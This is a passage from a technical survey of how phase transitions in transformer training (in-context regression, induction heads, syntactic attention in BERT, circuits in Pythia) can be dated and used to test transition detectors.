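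In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) turned this task into a testbed by limiting the number of rules. They drew a pool of M rules from a normal distribution and used only those in pretraining. Every sequence had new inputs and noise, so the network was trained on the same M rules many times but never on the same sequence twice. They then tested it on rules outside the pool.

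### Two ideal predictors

The best predictor for the pretraining data is a posterior average over the pool, called dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). It weights each known rule wᵢ by how well that rule fits the examples so far:

aᵢ = exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

dMMSE estimate of w = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If the rule could instead be any draw from the normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression, which ignores the pool:

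ridge estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X has one row for each earlier input, y lists the matching outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Both predictors multiply their estimate by the new x.

Suppose the pool contains two one-dimensional rules, w = 1 and w = −1, with σ² = 0.25, and the context contains a single example, x = 1 and y = 0.6. The rule w = 1 misses the example by 0.4 and gets a weight of 0.73, while w = −1 misses by 1.6 and gets 0.006. The dMMSE estimate is therefore 0.98. The ridge estimate is 0.6/(1 + 0.25) = 0.48. For a new input x = 2, dMMSE predicts 1.97 and ridge predicts 0.96.

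dMMSE is almost exactly right if the hidden rule was w = 1 and the noise was −0.4, and ridge is if it was a new rule, w = 0.5. More examples from the new rule don't help dMMSE. After a second example, x = 2 and y = 1.1, the ridge estimate moves to 0.53 and the dMMSE estimate to 1.00.

When the rule comes from the pool, both predictors approach it as examples accumulate, so they differ mainly early in a sequence. Measuring only at the last example could miss most of a change from one predictor to the other.

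For any finite pool, dMMSE has the lower pretraining loss, so a network that fully minimised its loss would always match dMMSE and do badly on new rules. But dMMSE's advantage shrinks as M grows, because a larger pool more closely resembles the normal distribution it was drawn from.

### The threshold across pool sizes

Raventós and colleagues used D = 8 and up to 16 examples per sequence. Their base model had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences. They compared it with each predictor by averaging the squared difference between the two sets of predictions and dividing by D.

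With up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks, the base model's loss closely matched that of dMMSE. With more tasks, the model moved away from dMMSE and towards ridge, doing much better than dMMSE on new tasks but with a higher pretraining loss. This shift was smooth, so the final losses alone don't provide a natural threshold.

Raventós and colleagues located the task-diversity threshold by doubling and quadrupling the batch size, which gave the network more sequences for each task without adding tasks. With pools of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data moved the network away from ridge regression, as one would expect if it was learning the pool better. With pools of 2¹⁵ tasks or more, the extra data moved it closer to ridge. The threshold is where the direction reverses, near 2^14.5, or about 23,000 tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

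A smaller model with 4 layers had a threshold near 2^11.5, or about 2,900 tasks, and the threshold stayed there with two and eight times as much data. This is fairly good evidence that the threshold isn't just the largest pool of tasks the network had time to memorise, although a much slower change might not show up even with eight times the data.

Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of two small models, one trained on M tasks and the other on a new task in every sequence, and checked whether the averaged model had a higher loss than the two originals. The increase was large when M was below about 2¹³ and small above that. The final networks therefore differ in their weights as well as their answers, but the change in the weights occurs at a somewhat different M from the threshold in behaviour.

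The threshold also depends on the set-up. Stronger weight decay lowered it, and making the small model wider or deeper raised it. In a larger model, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for D = 8, 16 and 32, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension.

The spread of the tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) drew tasks from a cap on a sphere and widened the cap. Networks generalised to tasks on the opposite side of the sphere once the cap extended about 120° from its centre, whatever the dimension.

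### Linear attention and a threshold at M = D

A solvable model puts the threshold far lower. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied a single attention layer without the usual normalisation step. Leaving out one extra term, its prediction is

prediction = x · Γ × (average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples)

The average of yᵢxᵢ is a rough estimate of the hidden rule, up to a scale factor, because the entries of x are uncorrelated. Training only fits the matrix Γ. The prediction is linear in Γ, so fitting it is also a regression problem, and Lu and colleagues could calculate the trained model's error when D is very large.

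They measured generalisation by the error on new tasks minus the error on pool tasks. When the context and the training set are also very large, this gap is

gap = (1 − M/D) × (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) for M < D

gap = 0 for M > D

where ρ is the noise variance and c is a constant that depends on the amount of training data relative to the context length. Without noise, the gap is just 1 − M/D, which has a simple interpretation. A pool of D/2 rules covers only half of the possible directions, so on average half of a new rule's variance lies in directions where Γ has learned nothing. Once M reaches D, the pool covers every direction.

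For D = 8 this gives a threshold of 8 tasks, compared with about 23,000 for the base transformer. One reason for the difference is that linear attention can't compute dMMSE, which needs exponential weights to pick out individual rules. Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that linear attention therefore can't show a transition towards memorising those rules. Its threshold is the number of tasks at which the pool covers all directions. A transformer can go on to learn the particular rules in the pool, and the threshold of Raventós and colleagues is the number of tasks at which further training stops moving it towards doing so.

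Architecture can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with ordinary attention and nonlinear layers, for D = 20, 40 and 80, and their gap approached zero at a pool size slightly below D. They trained these networks repeatedly on a fixed set of 10D² sequences (4,000 to 64,000), whereas Raventós and colleagues trained their base model on 128 million new ones. The two studies also define the threshold differently, but in both it grows roughly in proportion to D.

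*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) comes closer to giving transition times. It derives from the curvature of the loss how fast the weights of a one-layer linear network converge. This result could be used to calibrate a detector on the network's approach to a solution, but not on a later departure from ridge regression.

### Runs that approach ridge and then leave it

The threshold is a number of tasks, not a training step, but during training some networks with fewer tasks than the threshold first approach ridge and then move to dMMSE. Panwar and colleagues described signs of this in 2024. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied it in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, calling it "transient ridge".

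They trained two-layer transformers for 150,000 steps, again with D = 8 and 16 examples, on pools of 1 to 2¹⁵ tasks, plus one run with a new task in every sequence (M = ∞). All runs started from the same weights, and each larger pool contained the smaller ones. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge. The two trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended up between these predictors.

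The change shows up in the loss on new tasks, which falls while a network approaches ridge and rises again as it specialises in the pool. The pretraining loss gives no such sign, because dMMSE is better on the pool and so the loss can keep falling throughout. Carroll and colleagues recorded the step at which the loss on new tasks was lowest:

| Tasks in pool | Lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at step 150,000 |
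|---|---|---|
| 4 | step 40 | dMMSE |
| 16 | step 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 32 | step 3,180 | dMMSE |
| 64 | step 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | step 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | step 29,700 | between the two |
| 512 | step 34,400 | ridge |
| 1,024 | step 145,300 | ridge |
| ∞ | step 150,000 | ridge |

In the runs with 16 to 128 tasks, the step with the lowest loss can serve as a reference time for when the network starts to leave ridge. With 4 tasks, the network went straight to dMMSE and never came near ridge. With 512 tasks, the loss also had a lowest point, but the network never left ridge. Because every curve has a minimum, a rule for dating the departure should also require the loss to rise afterwards by a stated amount.

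The minimum marks only the start of the change. A midpoint can come from the relative distance that Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used to confirm both the diversity effect and the transient phase in three kinds of task, including linear regression:

relative distance = ½ + (distance to ridge − distance to dMMSE) / (2 × distance between ridge and dMMSE)

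The measure is 0 when the network matches ridge and 1 when the network matches dMMSE, so the step at which the measure passes 0.5 is a natural midpoint.

These dates also depend on the learning rate. Carroll and colleagues raised it steadily from zero over the first 50,000 steps, and every departure in the table began during that period. The run with 128 tasks started to leave ridge 5.7 times as late as the run with 16 when measured in steps, but about 33 times as late when measured by the sum of the learning rate over those steps. A lead time of 1,000 steps therefore covers much less learning at step 3,000 than at step 15,000.

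### Trajectories in principal components

Carroll and colleagues also looked for the change without using the two formulas. They recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at each checkpoint, combined the records from all runs, and applied PCA. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. The second component followed the difference between dMMSE and ridge, and the third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence contributed most to it. On a plot of the two components, networks with small pools went directly to dMMSE, while those with larger pools curved towards ridge on the way.

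Random walks produce similar arcs, so Carroll and colleagues treat the turn as meaningful only because it agrees with the loss on new tasks. Evenly spaced checkpoints also gave noticeably different curves from checkpoints concentrated early in training. It is better to test the plot as a detector than to take reference times from it.

### Whether the other runs would leave eventually

Runs above the threshold make good negative controls only if they would never leave ridge, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the small model of Raventós and colleagues, networks trained on pools of up to 2¹⁰ tasks came closest to ridge at a step that grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks in the pool. With larger pools, the distance to ridge kept shrinking until the end of training, even in runs of 2 million steps, although the same rule predicts that the closest approach would come sooner. The learning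 rate in those runs decayed to zero, which could have kept the networks from leaving. Carroll and colleagues held the learning rate constant after the first 50,000 steps, and their networks trained on 362 or more tasks still didn't leave ridge.

Carroll and colleagues explain the transient ridge phase as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Ridge, the simpler solution, is favoured at first, and dMMSE, the more accurate one, is favoured once there is enough data. Chen and colleagues worked out the same competition, between loss and LLC, for polygons. It implies that dMMSE should eventually replace ridge for any finite pool of tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest several reasons why this might not happen, including limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training, but they don't settle on one.

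Turnbull and Simon reach a similar prediction from kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features. They show that ridge is approximately dMMSE restricted to its low-degree polynomial terms. As the number of training sequences grows, their model learns the average rule in the pool, then something close to ridge, and finally the higher-degree terms that move its predictions towards individual rules. On this view, a network near ridge has not finished learning dMMSE, and there may be no separate ridge mechanism for a detector to find.

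The delay could also grow quickly with pool size. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to move from ridge-like to dMMSE-like behaviour grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, M. This needn't contradict the M^0.47 rule, which gives the time of the closest approach to ridge, not the later arrival at dMMSE. But the finding makes long delays plausible. If departure times grew with the square of M, Carroll and colleagues' 512-task network would leave ridge at about step 235,000, well after training stopped. If they grew in proportion to M, it would have left by about step 59,000.

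The safest control is the run with a new task in every sequence, because there is no pool of tasks to memorise and ridge regression is the best possible predictor for its training data. Runs with large finite pools match the test runs more closely, but they count as controls only for a stated length of training.

### Building a detector test

A basic test would run the detector on networks trained on 64, 90 and 128 tasks, which move away from ridge regression, and on networks trained on 362, 512 and 724 tasks, which stay with ridge regression for the whole run. The networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks are best left out of the false-alarm count because they moved only partly away from ridge regression and their training loss was still falling slowly at the end.

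Networks in both groups must first learn to use the examples. An alarm during this early period may be a correct response to a different transition, so it should not count as a false alarm in the controls or as early warning of the departure in the test runs. Scoring could start only after a network has come within a fixed distance of ridge.

A detector might also separate the two groups only by responding to pool size, which directly affects the training loss. Turnbull and Simon's results suggest a way to check for this. They kept the number of tasks fixed but changed the pool so that its higher-order statistics (those beyond the mean and covariance) no longer distinguished it from a normal distribution. This substantially delayed memorisation in transformers. Two runs with pools of equal size, only one of them altered this way, would therefore make a closer comparison than runs with 128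 and 512 tasks.

Existing runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Carroll and colleagues trained one network per pool size for each of four architectures, and all the runs in their main set used the same seed. Each run of the main architecture took three to four hours on Google's TPU chips, so repeating one pool size with 20 seeds would take 60 to 80 hours.

The reference time in all these runs is based on behaviour, because nobody has worked out how the networks compute either predictor. Carroll and colleagues caution that a network can match a formula on the test sequences without following it on every input. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies both behaviour and mechanism in a related task, in which networks predict the next state in a sequence. Those networks also generalised for a while before overfitting when the number of training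 tasks was intermediate. The paper tracks attention patterns over the same runs, including how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state.

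## Induction heads formed on synthetic data

Induction heads support a simpler kind of in-context learning than linear regression, and their mechanism is known. Small networks learn it within minutes on synthetic data, so researchers can measure when each part forms and test which parts determine when the transition happens.

### The induction circuit and its scores

In the sequence D K F B D, the first D was followed by K, so K is a good guess for what comes next. At each position, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the token before it and stores a copy, so the position of K holds a record that D came before it. At the second D, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there, K, to the output. Together the two heads form the induction circuit, which works on random tokens because the rule doesn't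 depend on what the tokens mean.

Each head has a score. The previous-token score is the average attention that a head pays from each token to the one immediately before it. The prefix-matching score uses a random sequence of n tokens, repeated once:

score = (1/n) × sum of the attention from position i to position i − n + 1, for i = n + 1 to 2n

In a sequence that repeats after n tokens, position i − n holds the earlier copy of the token at position i, and position i − n + 1 holds the token that followed it. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention from position i to position i − n + 1. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) used n = 50, where a perfect induction head scores 1 and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) used prefix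 matching to show that these heads form within one short window of language-model training. The score measures only attention, so a head can score well before the network has learned to copy the token the head attends to.

### In-context Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences each generated by a new random chain, usually with two or three possible tokens. The transformers therefore had to estimate each chain's probabilities from the sequence itself.

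It could ignore the sequence and guess uniformly, or use the frequency of each token so far (the unigram strategy). The best approach is the bigram strategy, which counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current token and needs the induction circuit. With k possible tokens, its probability for token j after token i is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where cᵢⱼ counts how often j has followed i, and Nᵢ counts how often anything has. After the sequence A A C B A A A C B A A C, in which B has followed C both times, the strategies give:

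| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Unigram | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| Bigram | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Throughout training, Edelman and colleagues measured how far the network's predictions were from those of each strategy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The predictions started close to uniform. The loss then fell quickly to the unigram level, improved only slightly for a long time, and fell again as the network moved from the unigram strategy towards the bigram one. As in linear regression, the step at which the network is equally far from both strategies can be used to date the transition. The attention patterns at the end of training match the induction circuit, so here evidence about the mechanism also supports the date based on behaviour.

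The experimenter can also change when this transition happens or prevent it. When Edelman and colleagues changed the chains so that token frequencies carried no useful information, networks learned the bigram strategy much faster, even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that the unigram solution delays the circuit's formation. One-layer transformers never made the second transition. In a harder version, where the next token depends on the previous two, three-headed networks passed through four stages, but single-headed ones did no better than the bigram strategy.

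As the circuit forms in a simplified model, the first layer also begins to favour tokens an odd number of places back, although only the token one place back is useful. Edelman and colleagues saw the same pattern in transformers shortly before the second drop in loss. A previous-token score would capture only part of this change, because it excludes attention to tokens three or five places back.

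### Abrupt learning in classification

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied a task that a network can solve with or without an induction circuit. Each sequence contains eight items with their labels, followed by a target item from the same class as at least one of them. The network can predict the target's label by copying it from the context or by storing every class's label in its weights. To measure in-context learning alone, Reddy tested the network on new classes with randomly assigned labels.

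In-context accuracy rose slowly and then jumped. There were 32 labels but at most eight in any sequence, so choosing at random from the labels in the context gives about 12.5% accuracy, compared with 3% when choosing from all 32. The network learned to do this during the slow rise. Attention from each label to its item, and from the target to the correct label, appeared only at the jump. When Reddy aligned six runs at the point where each reached 50% accuracy, these curves were very similar.

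Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a few adjustable numbers and kept the classifier that reads their output. Two numbers were enough to reproduce the jump: β, the strength of previous-token attention, and α, the strength of matching. In a further simplified version with N item-label pairs,

y = α × e^β / (e^β + N)

attention to the correct label = e^y / (e^y + 2N)

With N = 8, one part is almost useless without the other:

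| β | α | Attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 0 | 5 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 88% |

A third number describes how well the classifier reads the labels. It grows first, during a slow phase in which the network learns to choose among the labels in the context, and α and β then grow quickly. To test whether the slow phase matters, Reddy removed the reason for it by using only eight labels and including all of them in every sequence. Only two of six runs then learned the in-context solution, and the other four settled on a worse one.

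Data can favour the induction circuit by speeding up in-context learning, as when more context items come from the target's class, or by slowing memorisation, as when there are more classes or more variation within each class. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* supports this picture of a race, finding that the two subcircuits can be treated as largely independent. The data also affect how abrupt the change is. When *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) raised the share of sequences guaranteed to contain the target's class in a related task, accuracy improved more smoothly, with less distinct phases. Varying this share could show how abrupt a change must be for a given detector to find it.

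### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Reddy's measures show two kinds of attention appearing together, but not which of them delayed the transition. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by "clamping" part of a network's activity, which means fixing it in its fully trained form from the first step and training the rest.

Their two-layer transformers saw two labelled images and had to label a third from one of the same two classes. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them was no help. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while, then rose to almost 100%. In the clamping experiments, which left only one head active in the second layer, the loss behaved as follows:

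| Fixed from the start | Loss during training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | similar to the run with nothing fixed |
| All of the first layer's part | transition lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying to the output | short plateau, then a transition lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | nearly smooth decline |
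| First layer and matching | smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the timing depends mainly on three interacting subcircuits: the first layer, matching and copying. They illustrate the interaction with a product of three vectors, and a version with three numbers is enough to show how it works. Let the loss be ½(1 − abc)², so that gradient descent gives

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

and similar equations for b and c. If all three start at 0.1, their product takes 9.1 units of time to reach one half. With one number fixed at 1, it takes 2.3 units, and with two fixed, only 0.6 and without a plateau.

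This also shows how a progress measure can mislead. In the run with nothing fixed, *a* takes 8.1 units to reach one half, although it needs only 0.6 on its own. Its plot would show a long plateau and then a jump, both caused by its dependence on *b* and *c*. In Singh and colleagues' transformers, a measure of copying taken from checkpoints of a normal run also changed suddenly, even though the transformers learn copying smoothly when the other parts are already in place.

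Clamping can test whether a transition is delayed by the lack of a component or merely coincides with a change in it, which correlation can't do. Supplying the component from the start should make the transition happen earlier only if its absence was causing the delay. Clamping previous-token attention alone barely changed the timing, so the point when that attention finishes forming is a poor reference time in this task, however closely it coincides with the drop in loss. Clamping also explained two delays. Adding classes made matching slower to learn but not copying, while adding labels made copying slower to learn but not matching.

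More classes therefore delay the circuit here. In Reddy's task they favour it, because the networks there can also memorise and extra classes make memorising harder.

The interventions have side effects, though. Fixing the whole first layer also kept its output separate from the other signals, which made the second layer's task easier. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, possibly because some of those heads normally help with copying. Clamping, like other interventions, helps researchers choose a progress measure, but they still need that measure to date the transition.

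Researchers testing a detector on these networks have to decide which heads to measure. Singh and colleagues found several induction heads in each network. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the other heads together. Each head could learn the task when trained alone, but at a different time. A transition date based on one weak head could therefore be far from when the network as a whole changed.

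### What determines the time of formation

Since these early studies, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, have calculated how the time of formation depends on the length of the context. In their simplified two-layer transformer, only three numbers grow large, one each for previous-token attention, matching and output. A number has "emerged" when it first passes one half, and the circuit exists once all three have. With N item-label pairs in the context, they proved that the numbers always emerge in the same order:

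| Component | Time to emerge grows as |
|---|---|
| Output | N |
| Matching | N² |
| Previous-token attention | N² |

The output is learned first because even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which includes the right answer. Matching can then use the weak trace of each item that untrained attention leaves at its label. Once matching works, previous-token attention has a strong gradient and forms quickly. The proof assumes noise-free training from zero weights and a target that always matches the last pair. However, the order is similar in Reddy's reduced model, where the classifier is also learned first. In Edelman and colleagues' simplified model, the second layer also starts learning the solution before the first layer does.

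Aoyama and colleagues looked for a similar rule in networks trained on ordinary text. They trained mostly two-layer transformers on a billion tokens each, fitted straight segments to the prefix-matching score, and took the first bend as the start of the transition. With B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence,

steps to the transition ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference to the timing of the transition. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula predicts it at about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size moves the prediction to about 2,200 steps, or 71 million tokens, which is earlier in steps but later in tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, but this is partly because both are step counts multiplied by the same B × C.

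Aoyama and colleagues also found settings in which no induction heads formed within a billion tokens. In one, the context was 16 tokens or fewer. In another, they kept the batch and context sizes fixed but selected text so that only 30% of the passages contained repeated pairs of tokens. The second setting is a closer negative control because the network and the amount of data per step stay the same.

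A circuit can change suddenly without a sudden change in the data. In language-model pretraining, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction heads kept developing even when 95% of the training samples in the transition window were masked. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) relates the delay before a transition to how much of a mechanism is missing. In small transformers trained on parity questions, the delay was about as long for networks missing three parts of a five-part mechanism as for networks missing all of a three-part one. The two delays differed by a factor of 1.19 to 1.37.

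### Choosing the reference time

The most defensible date for the transition is the step at which the last necessary part is in place, which is how Muşat and colleagues define it. Dating it by the output alone would place it much too early for long contexts. By their scaling, when a context has four times as many pairs, the output takes about four times as long to form and the complete circuit about sixteen times as long. A detector that responds to the output would therefore seem to give a longer warning as the context grew, even though the detector had not improved.

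In an ordinary transformer, the prefix-matching score of the strongest head is a reasonable substitute, because a high score requires both the stored record and the match. The score still needs to be checked against the network's answers. In the example that Aoyama and colleagues plot, the score and the rank of the correct token changed at about the same time, while accuracy rose slightly later. Their checkpoints around 46 million tokens are also too far apart to measure a lead time of 200 steps. They saved one every 10 million tokens, which is about 600 steps in the example above.

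The parts may also emerge in a different order on different tasks. Previous-token attention emerges last in Muşat and colleagues' model, but Dong used it to predict when induction heads would appear in public language models. The median error was 5% on six models left out of the fitting, though Dong's error ranged from 4.4% to 13.0% depending on the threshold and on how the score was interpolated between checkpoints. A previous-token head can serve other purposes in ordinary text, which would explain why it forms earlier there. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the term "the induction phase transition" could refer to either of two changes whose training-token counts differ by a factor of 10 to 20.

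Reddy's runs with eight labels are especially useful for testing false alarms, because runs that differ only in their random seed and sampled data can succeed or fail. Six runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but networks of this size train quickly. A standard run by Singh and colleagues took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so 100 such runs would take about 12 hours. Their runs with the first layer and matching fixed would be a second kind of control. The network still learns to copy, but the loss declines smoothly, so a detector meant for abrupt transitions should not report one.

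## Transitions observed in language-model pretraining

Researchers can retrain the small networks from the last few sections hundreds of times. But pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, usually happens only once, so dating a transition depends on which checkpoints the developers saved.

### The induction window

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* followed 34 transformers through one training run each. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without the feed-forward layers (MLPs) that normally accompany attention. The full-scale ones had 4 to 40 layers and between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. To measure how much a model gains from earlier text, the team used an in-context learning score, averaged over many texts:

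score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

A negative score means that the model predicts the later token better. In models with more than one layer, this improvement was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, compared with less than 1.2 times before the rise.

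The rise took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. In the same window, heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared, and the loss curve had a small bump, the only stretch where the loss fell at an increasing rate. The models' path in a PCA plot of their losses on individual tokens also turned sharply. Random walks can produce such turns too, but the one-layer models, which serve as a comparison, showed neither the turn nor the other changes.

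Three of these four signs (the in-context learning score, the bump and the PCA plot) come from losses on text, so the four don't give independent dates. The edges of the window also come from the slope of the in-context learning score. The prefix-matching score is the only sign based on attention, and it is measured on random tokens, so it is the best reference for testing a detector that uses the loss.

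Losses on individual tokens suggest that the models learned to copy from earlier text during the window. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", where copying gives the wrong answer because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A general improvement in prediction wouldn't explain that decline.

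After the window, the gain stays at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, both in two-layer models and in the 13-billion-parameter model. The score can therefore show when this transition happens in models of very different sizes, but it would not reveal later changes in how they use context.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

The architectural change described earlier, which lets one-layer models go through the transition and brings it forward in two-layer ones, works by altering the keys. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a key for each earlier position. In the altered "smeared key" models, the key at position j is a blend:

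new key at j = α × key at j + (1 − α) × key at j − 1

Each head has its own learned α between 0 and 1. The blended key carries information about the previous token, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. The team trained altered models of only these two sizes, so it did not move the window in a large model.

The team also removed attention heads one at a time from the trained small models and measured the effect on the score. In models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. With MLPs the result is harder to interpret, because removing a head also changes the input to later layers. The full-scale models had no such test. The paper grades its own evidence as follows:

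| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | strong, causal | strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | strong, causal | medium, causal |
| Large | medium, correlational and mechanistic | medium, correlational |

For large models, the paper offers an alternative explanation. The window may be when layers first learn to build on each other's output, which would produce induction heads and several other mechanisms at once. The window's date would still be correct, but it would mark a broader change than the formation of induction heads.

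Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. But the team repeated the small-model experiments on a dataset of books and saw the same transition, so it isn't specific to one dataset.

A change in the small models' training schedule happens to provide a test for false alarms. The team reduced the weight decay at step 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens, and every loss curve deviated slightly there. The small models' window had already ended, so a detector that fires at that step is probably responding to the schedule. The learning rate is harder to rule out as a cause because it was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the window.

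### Syntactic attention and grammatical ability

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied a transition in which an internal structure appears before the ability that depends on it. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied superposition.) Using three random seeds, they trained BERT models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides.

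Some attention heads in BERT specialise in one grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they took the best head for each relation and checked how often a word's strongest attention link connected it to the correct grammatical partner. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. For example, a model has to score "These patients do respect themselves" higher than "These patients do respect himself".

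They dated each change at the step t where the measure f bends upwards most sharply:

break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The break in syntactic attention is called the "structure onset", and the break in BLiMP accuracy is called the "capabilities onset". Both occur during a steep drop in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000 in all three seeds, or between 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens at the paper's batch size. The structure onset comes at the start of this drop and the capabilities onset in its second part, so they are at most about 10,000 steps apart.

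The formula tends to date a change too early. For the logistic rise used earlier, which goes from 10% to 90% in 2,000 steps, setting Δ = 5,000 as in the paper's worked example puts the break about 2,660 steps before the midpoint, when the curve has reached only 0.3%. If the two measures rise equally fast, this bias largely cancels out of the gap between their onsets, but it would still shorten the lead time of any detector scored against either onset. A detector that fired when the curve reached 10% would be scored as about 1,660 steps late.

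Chen and colleagues checked that both changes remained abrupt when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores. They then tested the link between the two by adding a term to the training loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
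|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible, and the models ended up with lower grammatical ability. Their accuracy of 67% was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have learned some grammar in another way. When the researchers changed the timing of the structure onset, the capabilities onset still came after it, which is better evidence for the order than three unaltered runs. But across 25 public BERT models with different seeds, the amount of syntactic attention had no significant correlation with BLiMP accuracy, so someone who compared only finished models could easily have concluded that the structure was unimportant.

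The extra term acts on the strongest attention between linked words across all heads and layers, so it may also affect related structures, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

The suppressed runs are imperfect negative controls for a detector. Their loss also has a break at around step 6,000, which the paper attributes to a competing strategy that relies more on distant words. An alarm at that point should count as correct. An attention-based detector could also distinguish these runs from unsuppressed ones only because the extra term changes attention directly.

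One candidate statistic from the same runs is the intrinsic dimension of the model's representations, an estimate of how many independent directions they vary in. It fell for most of training, steeply just before the structure onset, but rose between the two onsets. Chen and colleagues used it to describe the runs and didn't build a detector from it.

### Circuits in the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced when several mechanisms emerged in Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task and checkpoint, they looked for a circuit, defined as the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried signals from an altered prompt.

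In one task, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". Name-mover heads perform the last step by attending to the correct name and copying it. They appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, as performance on the task improved or just before. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in an ordered series such as the days of the week, appeared at about the same time.

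These points in training were similar across model sizes. One explanation Tigges and colleagues favour is that models learn common patterns first, and all Pythia models were trained on the same data. If so, the agreement may not extend to models trained on other data. The researchers also warn that the results might differ for more complex tasks.

Individual heads were much less stable than the mechanism. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but performance on the task held up. Near the end of training, another head replaced the model's main successor head. Tigges and colleagues measured how much performance on the name task depended on each step of the reverse-engineered algorithm. These shares stayed fairly constant after the circuit formed, even as the heads changed.

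A reference time should come from the combined score of all attention heads that perform the same function, because the time for a single head may only mark when one head takes over from another. A weight-based detector that fires at 30 billion tokens may have detected a real change that leaves the algorithm intact. Such alarms should be counted separately from hits and false alarms for the formation of the circuit.

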